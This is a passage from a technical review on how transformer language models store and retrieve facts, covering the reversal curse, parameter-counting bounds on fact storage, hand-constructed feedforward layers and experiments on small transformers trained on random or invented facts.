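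When the researchers strengthened the features for known entities on the Batkin question, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. A general mechanism should behave this way when the particular fact is missing, because it can supply a sport but has no information about which one is correct. Another example shows that recognizing a name is separate from recalling a fact about it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the features for known entities were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

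These interventions needed unusually large changes, and one of them, activating the features for unknown names, failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues think they have identified only part of the circuit, and report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Facts in reverse

Reversed questions separate the two accounts more clearly. If the model gets from a country to its capital by adding a vector r, the same vector leads back:

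Warsaw ≈ Poland + r, so Poland ≈ Warsaw − r

If a model finds a country's capital by adding a general offset, it would have to learn only once that completing "Warsaw is the capital of" requires subtracting that offset. Every pair should then work in both directions, including pairs that appeared in only one direction during training. In GPT-2 Medium, subtracting the uppercasing vector produced lower-case answers.

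A lookup entry works in only one direction. A neuron whose key matches Poland and whose value promotes "Warsaw" contributes almost nothing when the question is about Warsaw. Recalling Poland from Warsaw would require a second neuron with a key for Warsaw and a value for Poland.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of generalization by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. One fact was that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, and rephrased each one 30 times. They also included facts in both orders, to help the model learn that facts can be reversed. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the exact answer to new questions.

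| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the training sentences put the name before the description, models asked a question containing the description gave the right name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models did no better. Models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure concerns what training stores in the weights.

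Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When given the parent from one of these pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The training data probably explains part of this gap, since few texts introduce Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then name Tom Cruise as her son.

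A theorem in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) shows how a model can fail to answer reversed questions about facts it has learned. In a simplified model, one block of a weight matrix holds the forward facts and another block would have to hold the reversed ones. Training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores no higher than any wrong one. Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.

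These results are strong evidence that models learn new facts in one direction, but weaker evidence against an offset for capitals. First, the invented descriptions were things like the composer of a particular work, and a model may not have a clean offset for such relations. Second, the symmetry in the equation assumes that the model represents "Warsaw" the same way when it reads the word and when it predicts it, but many models use separate vectors for the two. Training on "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" can then bring the representation of Poland closer to the output vector of "Warsaw" without bringing the representation of Warsaw closer to the output vector of "Poland". A fact stored as an offset can therefore still be one-directional.

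### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Much of the later work has changed how models train. An ordinary language model predicts each token only from those before it, so "A is B" trains it to predict B from A and never A from B. Models that fill in hidden words also learn to predict A from B. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversed task where Llama reached 0%. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) argues theoretically that masked diffusion models, which also predict hidden words, reduce the problem.

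In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once in normal order and once in reverse, while keeping names intact. They argue that more text alone won't solve the reversal curse, because most facts are so rare that many appear in only one order, even in trillions of tokens.

A model that answers reversed questions correctly may still store the two directions as separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two ways of training on hidden words across four tests of reversal. Reversal worked only when training had explicitly made the model predict the entity that it would later have to name. Simple classifiers and distances between representations suggested that the models store the forward and reversed facts as separate entries. Per-entity lookup would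 produce separate entries, whereas a reusable vector that the model could add or subtract would make the second entry unnecessary.

The gap between direct and reversed questions is now much smaller in the strongest models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, without thinking, recalled 82.9% of stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. Thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. These facts come from Wikipedia, and the training data may well contain many of them in both directions, so the figures aren't comparable with those for invented celebrities.

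Calderon and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions and found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and were easier in 9 of the 13 models. They take this as a sign that the models associate the two entities in both directions but fail to retrieve the reversed answer. But a one-way table could produce the same result. If a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is among the options, a model can check that option using its forward entry for Oasis, without an entry that leads from the club to the band. Thinking may help in the same way, by letting the model generate candidates and check each one.

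### Teaching a model one fact about a new entity

A better test would teach a model one fact about an invented entity and check which other questions it can then answer. For example, researchers could invent a few hundred countries, assign each a real city at random, and fine-tune a model only on sentences such as "The largest city in Zembria is Porto". They would then ask the model what Zembria's capital, language and currency are, and which country Porto belongs to.

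If fine-tuning creates an entry for one combination of country and question, the model should improve only on the question about the largest city. If it changes the representation of Zembria, and shared mechanisms use that representation to answer other questions, the model should also tend to name Porto as the capital and perhaps Portuguese as the language. These guesses would be reasonable because largest cities are often capitals and people in Porto speak Portuguese. The experiment would need a second group of countries that appear in training without any city, to measure how often the model gives these answers anyway.

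The results would be clearer if the researchers gave each country a new token and trained only that token's vector. The model could then store the new fact only in that vector. If the model learned the largest city and also named Porto as the capital, the existing layers must contain a way to get from a country to its capital that works even for a country they have never processed.

Entity-by-entity lookup could still explain this result if training moved the vector of Zembria close to that of Portugal, because later layers with an entry for Portugal might then respond to Zembria as well. To test for this, researchers could teach the model two facts about each invented country that no real country combines, such as Porto as its largest city and Finnish as its language. A vector copied from Portugal would give the wrong language, and one copied from Finland would give the wrong city. If the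 model learned both facts and still named Porto as the capital, a shared readout would be the more likely explanation, though a mixture of entries for several real countries could still produce the same result.

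## What a lookup table costs in parameters

If researchers assign cities to invented countries at random, a model must store every assignment to answer correctly, because no rule shortens the list. Counting the possible assignments gives the minimum space the list needs, which is the same for a relation offset, a lookup table or any other mechanism.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a model has to store F facts, each with V equally likely answers. Then V^F different lists of answers are possible. A memory of B bits can distinguish only 2^B lists, so the model needs

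B ≥ log₂(V^F) = F log₂ V

Choosing one of 200 capitals takes log₂ 200, or about 7.64 bits, so storing the capitals of all 200 countries takes about 1,500 bits. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each has 16,384 bits, which is enough bits to hold every capital. But a single vector added just before the output can't select a different capital for each country, so a later layer would have to use the country to find the matching entry in the vector.

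If a million people come from 1,000 towns and nothing about them hints at the town, a list of their birthplaces takes about 10 million bits. That would fill more than 600 such vectors, so no single relation vector can hold the list, whatever later layers do. Even if every name narrowed the choice to 100 towns, the list would still take 6.6 million bits.

The type of answer is much cheaper to store than the pairings. Specifying which 1,000 of 50,000 tokens are towns takes about 7,100 bits, which would fit in one vector. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove a lower bound that contains both costs. For S subjects, R relations, D possible answers per relation and a vocabulary of V tokens, a model that makes no errors needs

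B ≥ SR log D + (1 − c) RD log(V/D)

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. SR log D is the cost of the pairings, which grows with the number of subjects. The rest is the cost of knowing which tokens can answer each relation, and it stays the same however many subjects there are. A relation offset can cover only this fixed part.

A model without enough space for every fact does best by storing the ones that come up most often. With 5 million bits, it could keep about half of the million birthplaces.

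### Facts as a sum of outer products

The linear table for Poland and China, described with the relation maps, is a weight matrix W that adds up one outer product per fact, multiplying the answer's output vector u by the subject's vector e. Every lookup is exact if the subject vectors are perpendicular. But a space of d dimensions has only d perpendicular directions, so a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix could store only 1,000 facts with perpendicular subject vectors.

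Nichani and colleagues instead give each token a fixed random vector of length 1. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two such vectors is typically about 0.03 (1/√d), so they are almost perpendicular. Multiplying W by the vector for Poland then gives

W e_Poland = u_Warsaw + (e_China·e_Poland) u_Beijing + …

Every other stored fact adds noise to the result. The right answer scores about 1. Each of the other facts randomly raises or lowers a wrong answer's score by roughly 1/d, and N of them together change it by about √N/d. The table gives estimates for d = 1,000.

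| Facts stored | Typical size of a wrong answer's score | Highest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 1.5 |

With 100,000 facts, some wrong answer usually scores higher than the right one. Nichani and colleagues prove that the matrix gets every fact right if its d² weights outnumber the facts by a factor that depends only on powers of log N. The proof assumes that each subject has a different answer, as countries have different capitals. If many subjects share answers, a linear memory may hold as few as d facts.

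A feedforward layer can suppress the leaks by using its nonlinearity to raise the similarity between two subjects to a higher power. A similarity of 0.03 becomes about 0.00003 when cubed, while a perfect match stays at 1. Nichani and colleagues prove that a layer with m neurons can store about N facts when m × d exceeds N by logarithmic factors. When they trained such layers, the number of weights needed for 99% accuracy grew in proportion to N log N. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that a trained one-layer transformer also reaches a capacity of about m × d under some conditions.

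These results treat the token vectors as given. Training can also change those vectors, which lowers the cost to the layer.

### Layers built by hand

A layer with one neuron per fact needs 2d weights for each fact, or 2 billion weights for a million birthplaces at d = 1,000. Efficient storage has to spread each fact over many neurons and use each neuron for many facts. This may be why the Google DeepMind team found no readable entries for individual athletes.

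Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, show how to build an efficient layer without training it:

1. For each answer, they choose the output vector that ranks it ahead of all other answers by the widest margin.
2. They compress these vectors with a random matrix into codes of about log V numbers. Random projection changes dot products only slightly, so the right answer still ranks first after the same matrix expands the code again.
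3. They find weights that turn each subject's vector into the code of its answer. The layer is gated, as in Llama, which means that it multiplies two weighted sums of the input and passes one of them through a nonlinearity first. With the gate weights fixed at random, the other weights follow from a system of linear equations, with one equation per fact for each number in the code.

The layer stores a short code for each fact instead of a full output vector, so its parameter count grows with F log V instead of F × d. The count also depends on how well separated the answers' output vectors are. Dugan and colleagues measure this separation with a score they call decodability. In their formula, halving the score quadruples the number of parameters. Decodability predicted the capacity of both trained and constructed layers (R² above 0.97).

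The bound for Nichani's construction is larger by a factor of log¹¹ V, which is over a billion for 1,000 answers. Such bounds are therefore more useful for comparing growth than for estimating actual size. When Dugan and colleagues implemented Nichani's construction, it needed more than 100 times as many parameters as trained layers. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) reports that the number of parameters in the newer layers grows at the same rate as in trained ones.

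Dugan and colleagues also placed their layers inside a one-layer transformer, which learned to recall over 99% of the facts. They removed the residual connections and froze some of the attention weights, because otherwise the transformer could store the facts in attention. The result shows that attention can learn to query a feedforward table, but not that a transformer would develop this arrangement by itself.

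Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, simplify the construction and analyse its margin, which is the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong one. For random token vectors, they prove that

margin ≥ 1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal from the right fact, and the rest is the leakage from all the others. To keep the margin steady, the number of weights has to grow in proportion to F log F, which matches the growth rate in the counting argument. If the subject or answer vectors cluster together, the layer needs more weights.

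The best version of Garcia and colleagues' layer needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer, while Nichani's construction needed 10 to 104 times as many as theirs. Garcia and colleagues also found that a layer can store every fact and still be of little use to a transformer. Attention gives the layer a noisy version of the subject's vector, with more noise when the prompt contains more irrelevant tokens, so the margin has to be well above zero.

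Any feedforward layer provably equals a lookup over enough stored examples, where the output for a new input is a weighted sum of the outputs for those examples. This holds even for a layer that returns nearly the same vector for every country, so the equivalence isn't evidence that real layers work as lookup tables.

Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to retrieve each book's author from a frozen feedforward layer, then replaced that layer with one in which 10% of the facts were different. The edit scored 0.999 on a combined measure of changed and unchanged facts, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. The facts were clearly in the layer, but the researchers had put them there, and their theory doesn't yet cover layers in large pretrained models.

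### The relation vector as part of an address

A feedforward table has to answer different questions about the same country, so its key must contain both the country and the relation. An example from Dugan and colleagues shows how one addition can provide this. Let eᵢ be a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and give the layer the input x = eᵢ − eⱼ. The layer computes

output = sum of the entries of ReLU(x) ⊙ Ax

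where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. ReLU(x) is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere, so i selects a row of the matrix A, and eⱼ selects a column. If i stood for a country and j for a relation, adding −eⱼ would be a relation offset, the same for every country, and the answers would still be in the table A.

Nichani and colleagues use the same idea in a one-layer transformer. Each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant tokens. Attention ignores the irrelevant tokens and adds the subject and relation vectors, and the feedforward layer maps the sum to the answer. They prove that this works for all S × R facts if the feedforward layer has S × R weights, up to logarithmic factors.

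In a second design, attention stores the facts without a feedforward layer. "Poland" raises the scores of all the answers about Poland, "capital" raises the scores of all capitals, and "Warsaw" scores highest because both words raise it. This resembles the summed contributions that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8b. The relation's contribution is a true offset here, and the model stores the pairings with each subject. This design needs vectors with at least about as many dimensions as a relation has answers, so it suits relations with few answers. In training experiments, transformers could trade attention weights for feedforward weights and still store the same facts.

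Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) give a simpler construction in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*. All token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and each neuron squares the match between its key and the input. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with keys Poland + capital, China + capital and Poland + currency. Their values raise the scores of "Warsaw", "Beijing" and "złoty" respectively.

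| Input | Warsaw | Beijing | złoty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poland + capital | **4** | 1 | 1 |
| China + capital | 1 | **4** | 0 |
| Poland + currency | 1 | 0 | **4** |
| China + currency | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the vector for "capital" raises "Warsaw" by 3 points for Poland but by only 1 point for China. The difference comes from the square. For a subject s, a relation r and a key k,

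(s·k + r·k)² = (s·k)² + (r·k)² + 2(s·k)(r·k)

and the last term is nonzero only when both the country and the relation match the key. The "capital" vector would therefore pass a transfer test from Poland to China, like any vector that signals the relation to a later table. Merullo's transplant avoided this problem in the late feedforward layers by overwriting them. For currency, the table has no entry for China, so the last row is a tie.

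The full construction uses three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer. One returns the answer, one the relation and one the subject, so a reversed question needs its own neuron. Two relations that connect the same pair share neurons, as "capital" and "largest city" would for Poland and Warsaw. With 200 countries and 200 cities, the layer would need 120,000 neurons. Huang and colleagues note that using Nichani's random vectors would make it much smaller.

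Huang and colleagues use the feedforward layer they built to study prompts such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The transformer has to identify the hidden relation, then add it to Curie's vector to find the answer. A plain sum of the first four names can't identify the relation because it doesn't record who goes with which country, so a relation that swapped the two countries would fit equally well. Fine-tuning solves this by giving one pair more attention than the other. With weights of 0.4 for each member of one pair and 0.1 for each member of the other, the true relation scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the swapped one scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Eight training prompts were often enough for high accuracy, since the model had to learn only how to look up facts it already stored. A similar attention pattern appeared when they trained the feedforward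 layer instead of building it.

A transformer may learn the relation part before it learns the table. Nichani and colleagues trained a simplified model on 16 subjects and 4 relations with 8 possible answers each. The loss first fell from log 32 to log 8 and plateaued, which means the model was choosing at random among the 8 answers for the given relation. It later learned which answer went with each subject and relation, and the loss fell to zero. They prove that learning happens in this order in the simplified model when there are many more subjects than relations.

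### One network for a rule and its exceptions

The constructions above store arbitrary facts, but language also has rules with exceptions. For example, "jumped" follows the past-tense rule and "went" doesn't. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, ask when one network can learn both. Their inputs are random vectors labeled +1 or −1. A fixed linear rule sets most of the labels, and coin flips set the remaining fraction ε. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random. The network has to reproduce the random labels it was trained on and apply the rule to new inputs.

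A linear classifier can't do both well. Even if it learned the rule perfectly, it would get only half of the coin flips right. Farné and colleagues show that a very wide network with fixed random features can do both, and that its behaviour depends on how it measures the similarity ρ of two inputs. In their analysis, the measure reduces to

K(ρ) = pρ + qρ²

For two different random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, ρ is about 0.03 and ρ² is about 0.001, while both are 1 for an input compared with itself. The pρ term therefore lets the network apply what it learns to new inputs. The qρ² term matters almost only when the same input returns, like an entry in a lookup table.

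With squared error as the training loss, the network stores every coin flip and learns the rule as well as any network of this kind when

q/p = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This ratio is 0.94 if a tenth of the labels are random and 5.3 if half are, so a network with more exceptions has to put more weight on the table-like part. If q is below this ratio, the network learns the rule best with a penalty on large weights, but the penalty makes it forget some of the exceptions. If q is above the ratio, the network remembers every exception but applies the rule less accurately.

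In one setting with a tenth of the labels random, the best network made errors on 20.8% of new inputs, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. This gap widens with more data because the network's error falls with the square root of the number of examples, while the best possible error falls in proportion to the number itself. The hinge loss, another common training loss, gave similar results, but no ratio was ideal for both tasks.

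Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn their own features. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs on 6,144 images, 1,228 of which were pictures of cars with random labels. They froze the features and refitted only the final step. With random features, the setting that worked best on new cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the best setting still got every car label right. This task is easier than learning exceptions in language, though, because cars look very different from cats and dogs, while the spelling of "go" doesn't mark it as irregular.

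## Small transformers trained on random facts

In a pretrained model, it is hard to tell whether a country's vector already contained the capital before a given feedforward layer processed it. This is easier to determine in a small transformer trained from scratch on random facts, because researchers can look for where it stored the pairings.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts. The feedforward layer learned a rule that works for any subject, and the subjects' vectors stored the individual facts.

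### When adding a vector is enough

Nichani's capacity results assume fixed random token vectors, which contain no facts. Ravfogel and colleagues let training choose the vectors, and in the simplest case this makes the feedforward layer unnecessary. Suppose that every answer belongs to only one subject and one relation. Each subject gets a code, each relation gets a code, and the vectors have two parts:

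Poland = (p, 0)

capital of = (0, c)

Warsaw = (p, c)

For every fact, the vectors of the subject and the relation add up to the vector of the answer. An attention layer that adds the vectors of "Poland" and "capital of" therefore recalls Poland's capital exactly. For N subjects and R relations, the vectors need only about 6 log₂(NR) entries.

This is a pure relation offset, because the vector for "capital of" is the same for every country. The model stores the link between Warsaw and Poland in Warsaw's output vector, which contains the code for Poland.

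The design fails when relations share answers. Suppose Porto is the capital of invented country A and the largest city of invented country B. If Porto's vector combined the codes of both countries and both relations, Porto would wrongly score as high for "largest city of A" as for "capital of A".

### A feedforward layer that selects

The main theorem covers shared answers. Each of R relations assigns every one of N subjects a different answer from the same list of N answers. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can recall all N × R facts with vectors of dimension

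d = 6R log₂ N + 1

and a feedforward layer whose number of neurons is of order R log N. (This layer has three weight matrices instead of the usual two.)

In their construction, every answer has a code of 6 log₂ N entries, each either 1 or −1. A subject's vector consists of the codes of its R answers, one after the other, followed by a zero. The vector for relation number j is zero except for the last entry, which is j. Attention adds the two vectors, and the feedforward layer then computes a penalty for each block ℓ of the sum:

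penalty = 2 |j − ℓ|

It sends every entry a of the block through

ReLU(a − penalty) − ReLU(−a − penalty)

The penalty is 0 for the block that the question is about, so its entry comes out unchanged. The penalty is at least 2 for every other block, so both terms are zero. The layer adds up the blocks, which leaves only the code of the right answer.

For example, suppose there are two relations, where relation 1 is the capital and relation 2 is the largest city. Let the codes be (1, 1) for Ankara, (1, −1) for Istanbul and (−1, 1) for Warsaw. Turkey's vector is then (1, 1, 1, −1, 0), and Poland's is (−1, 1, −1, 1, 0) because Warsaw is both its capital and its largest city.

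| Question | Sum of the two vectors | Penalties | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, capital | (1, 1, 1, −1, 1) | 0 and 2 | (1, 1) | Ankara |
| Turkey, largest city | (1, 1, 1, −1, 2) | 2 and 0 | (1, −1) | Istanbul |
| Poland, capital | (−1, 1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 and 2 | (−1, 1) | Warsaw |
| Poland, largest city | (−1, 1, −1, 1, 2) | 2 and 0 | (−1, 1) | Warsaw |

No weight in the layer refers to a country or a city. If someone adds Zembria with the vector (1, −1, 1, 1, 0), the same layer gives Istanbul as its capital and Ankara as its largest city.

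The layer would still fail Merullo's transplant test. Its output for Turkey's capital is the code for Ankara, so copying that output into a run on Poland would promote "Ankara", just as a lookup table entry would. A layer can therefore apply a general rule and still produce a different output for each subject. The GPT-2 vector that turned China into Beijing must work differently, because it did not encode a particular city.

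The construction doesn't save memory overall. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, it needs vectors of 1,153 entries each, so the table of subject vectors has about 4.7 million. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that it uses about as many parameters in total as a lookup table in the layer would. But it stores the facts in the token vectors, which the model only has to fetch.

They also give a version without a feedforward layer, in which one attention head per relation does the selecting, so the theorem shows that a feedforward layer can do this job but not that it must.

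### What training finds

To test whether training arrives at such a solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects, varying the number of relations from 2 to 16 and the vector dimension from 32 to 768. Attention gave every token the same weight, so it could not do the selecting. Models with learned attention gave similar results. In a control, they froze the subjects' input vectors at their random starting values and trained everything else.

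With learned vectors, the models memorized all facts at every number of relations once the vectors had 128 dimensions. With frozen vectors, 16 relations required 512 dimensions. The feedforward layer has four times as many neurons as the vectors have dimensions, so the frozen model needed about 16 times as many feedforward weights. The learned solution also uses far fewer dimensions than the one in the proof, which would need 1,153 for the same facts.

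The gap between learned and frozen vectors widens as the number of subjects, N, grows. The experiments used 8 relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects, and measured the smallest dimension d at which accuracy passed 95%. With learned vectors, each doubling of N added about the same number of dimensions, as the theorem predicts. With frozen vectors, the required dimension grew roughly in proportion to N when the layer had 64 neurons, and to √N when the number of neurons grew with d. Both rates are consistent with the model storing the facts in its feedforward weights, because the number of weights is proportional to d in the first case and to d² in the second.

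The facts could also be read from the learned vectors. For each relation, the researchers fitted a matrix that turns a subject's vector into the vector of its answer, and tested it on subjects left out of the fit. Accuracy was almost perfect for all models with enough dimensions, but at chance when the subject vectors were frozen. Since the facts are random, each answer must have been in the subject's own vector, as seemed likely for the relation maps in pretrained models.

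The same matrices allowed targeted edits. To change a subject's answer for one relation, the researchers ran that relation's matrix backwards, as in the causality test for relation maps. They scored the edits with

selectivity = √(A × C)

where A is how often the model gave the new answer and C is how often its answers for the other relations stayed the same. An edit that always produced the new answer but ruined all the others would score zero. Selectivity was high in every setting with enough dimensions. The researchers report the best result over several versions of the inverse matrix, so the scores are somewhat flattering, but the edits do show that the layer reads different relations from largely separate parts of the vector.

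### New facts in an unchanged layer

The strongest test replaced all the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained model, drew new random answers for every subject and relation, and computed a new vector for each subject:

new subject vector = (codes of its new answers) × W⁺

Here W combines the matrices they had fitted for the individual relations, and W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a kind of inverse for matrices that have no exact one. They did no further training and described the model's accuracy on the new facts as substantial. The same procedure on models trained with frozen subject vectors gave accuracy near chance.

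This experiment is the cleanest demonstration of a reusable feedforward rule because the new facts didn't exist during training, so the layer can't have stored them. It must have learned a way to pick the requested answer from a subject's vector. In a pretrained model, even if a relation map estimated from eight countries works for a ninth, the weights may still contain an entry for that country.

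The result depends just as much on memory, though, because the researchers wrote the new answers into the subject vectors. If a subject had a random vector, the layer would have nothing to select and would return an arbitrary city. The model still stores information separately for each entity, in its subject vector, and the layer only makes that information usable.

Skipping the retraining was essential because training can apparently store new facts in the subject vectors whatever the layer does. In some settings, models trained with frozen vectors also reached high accuracy on the new facts once the researchers retrained the subject vectors, even though their layers had not learned a general selector.

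When Garcia and colleagues swapped a feedforward layer they had built to store facts, the answers changed with it. A transformer can therefore work with either general relation offsets or entity-by-entity lookup.

### Errors when the vectors are too small

The theory also predicts that if the vectors are too short to keep 16 answers apart, the blocks have to share dimensions and the model will mix up different facts about the same subject. Ravfogel and colleagues classified every error made by models that were too small for their 4,096 subjects and 16 relations.

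| Subject vectors | Dimension | Accuracy | Errors with the right subject but the wrong relation | Errors with the answer of a similar subject | Errors with an answer similar to the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
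| Random guess | – | – | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

For the three learned models, 84% to 89% of the errors were of a predicted kind, and nearly all of those were like naming Istanbul as Turkey's capital. The 48-dimensional model gave the right answer an average probability of 36% and the other 15 answers for the same subject a combined 34%. When it was wrong, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

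Frozen models of similar accuracy made this error much less often, but still far more often than chance. The error pattern is therefore useful evidence, but not proof, of where a model stores its facts.

Ravfogel and colleagues compare these errors with the way language models confuse one capital with another, and leave the test on pretrained models to future work. The comparison fits only a small part of their data. When GPT-2 gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia after the transplant, its answer had the right relation but the wrong subject, and this type made up about 3% of the learned models' errors.

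### Questions that take several steps

A selector can't easily answer a question like "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", because x's vector contains the wife's name but not her mother's. To answer in a single pass, the model could also store the answers to all two-step questions in x's vector, which would be 256 answers per subject with 16 relations. Alternatively, a feedforward layer could store every pair of subject and relation as a separate neuron, and the model could apply such a layer once per step. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that both designs work and that a model without intermediate text can't avoid a trade-off of this kind. Multi-step questions are therefore a reason to keep a table in the feedforward layers even if the vectors are good enough for single facts.

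If the model writes down the wife's name first, it avoids the problem, since her vector contains her mother's name. In models with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, training with written intermediate steps gave almost perfect accuracy on questions with up to four steps and 16 relations. Without written intermediate steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations increased.

### From random facts to real names

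Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer model with 7.3 million parameters on about 184,000 sentences with real facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. It recalled 99.4% of the facts in a sample. A linear readout from the token vectors found the right answer for 71% of the subjects left out of the fit, compared with 52% for a readout taken after the transformer layer. When each name was a single token, the readout from the subject's vector was over 97% accurate.

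The main limit of the study is that every subject in the random-fact experiments has its own token, so training can write facts directly into that token's vector. "Michael Jordan" has no such token, so the memory must be in the early layers that build his vector, as the study of athletes in Pythia suggests. For this reason, Ravfogel and colleagues expect that the geometric structure may appear in the middle layers of large models, but they have only correlations for pretrained models. Their theory also covers just one layer, and their random facts leave out related facts, typed answers and differences in frequency.

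### When a lookup table and a geometry compete

Even when a lookup table would do, training may organize the vectors instead. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models to memorize the links of a network, such as which points are neighbours. They distinguish two ways to score a possible neighbour v of a point u:

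associative memory: score = e_u · W e_v

geometric memory: score = e_u · e_v

In an associative memory, the vectors e are arbitrary and the matrix W stores the links, like a lookup table. In a geometric memory, the positions of the vectors encode the links. Suppose a model learns that A is next to B and B is next to C. An associative memory has no entry linking A and C, but a geometric memory tends to place all three close together, so A and C become related even though the model never saw them as a pair.

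The researchers tested this on networks in which many separate paths branch out from one central point. The models memorized every link and, for some of the paths, also learned to name the first point when given the last. They could then do this for paths they had not practised, in some cases with 100% accuracy and on networks with up to 50,000 points. A model using a lookup table would have to follow the path link by link, which should be very hard to learn from the final answer alone. In the trained models, the vectors for the two ends of each path lay close together, even after training on the links alone.

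The models could have learned a lookup table instead. With frozen vectors, small versions of them fitted the links using a single trainable layer. In wide models, a lookup table formed after two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. For networks like these, the table takes at most about twice as much space as the geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open why the models still learn the geometry, and suspect that transformers learn a mixture of the two.

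This evidence favours storage in the vectors over storage in the layer, but it applies less to capitals than to facts that form chains. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the associative view sufficient for unconnected facts, and a list of countries and capitals is close to that. Larger networks also needed training on every link in both directions, which avoids the reversal curse.

### Invented biographies

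Random facts can also be written as ordinary sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. They trained a model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the other half.

With one biography per person, the model completed the biographies almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it correctly answered 96.6%.

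To find the reason, Allen-Zhu and Li trained classifiers to predict each attribute at different points in the biography. In the model trained on single biographies, accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2% until the word just before it, then jumped to almost 100%. The model had probably learned that someone with this birthday and this university works at this company, so a question that gave only the person's name lacked the details it needed. After training on the varied biographies, classifiers could predict all six attributes right after the name.

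The result fits a combination of the two accounts. The questions about the first half of the people taught the model a way to get an employer from a name, and this also worked for the second half. But it worked only if the model had already stored each person's employer under that person's name. The experiment doesn't show which layers store the employers.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how an 8-layer model learned similar biographies and found three stages. The model first learned which answers are common for each attribute, which is the part a relation offset could supply. Its performance then plateaued for a long time, with the length of the plateau almost proportional to the number of people. It learned facts about individuals only after the plateau.

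During the plateau, the model learned where to direct its attention. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by training a second model from scratch with attention patterns copied from the first. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because attention then goes to the words that indicate the type of answer rather than to the name.

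The third stage looks like per-entity lookup in the feedforward layers. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on new people, it quickly forgot many facts about the old ones, while its attention patterns hardly changed. Fine-tuning on some of the old people did not cause this forgetting. A small feedforward network without attention showed the same forgetting on a simple recall task, so new entries in a feedforward layer can overwrite old ones. The forgetting in the full model could also have come partly from changes to the token vectors, which old and new people share if they have a name in common.

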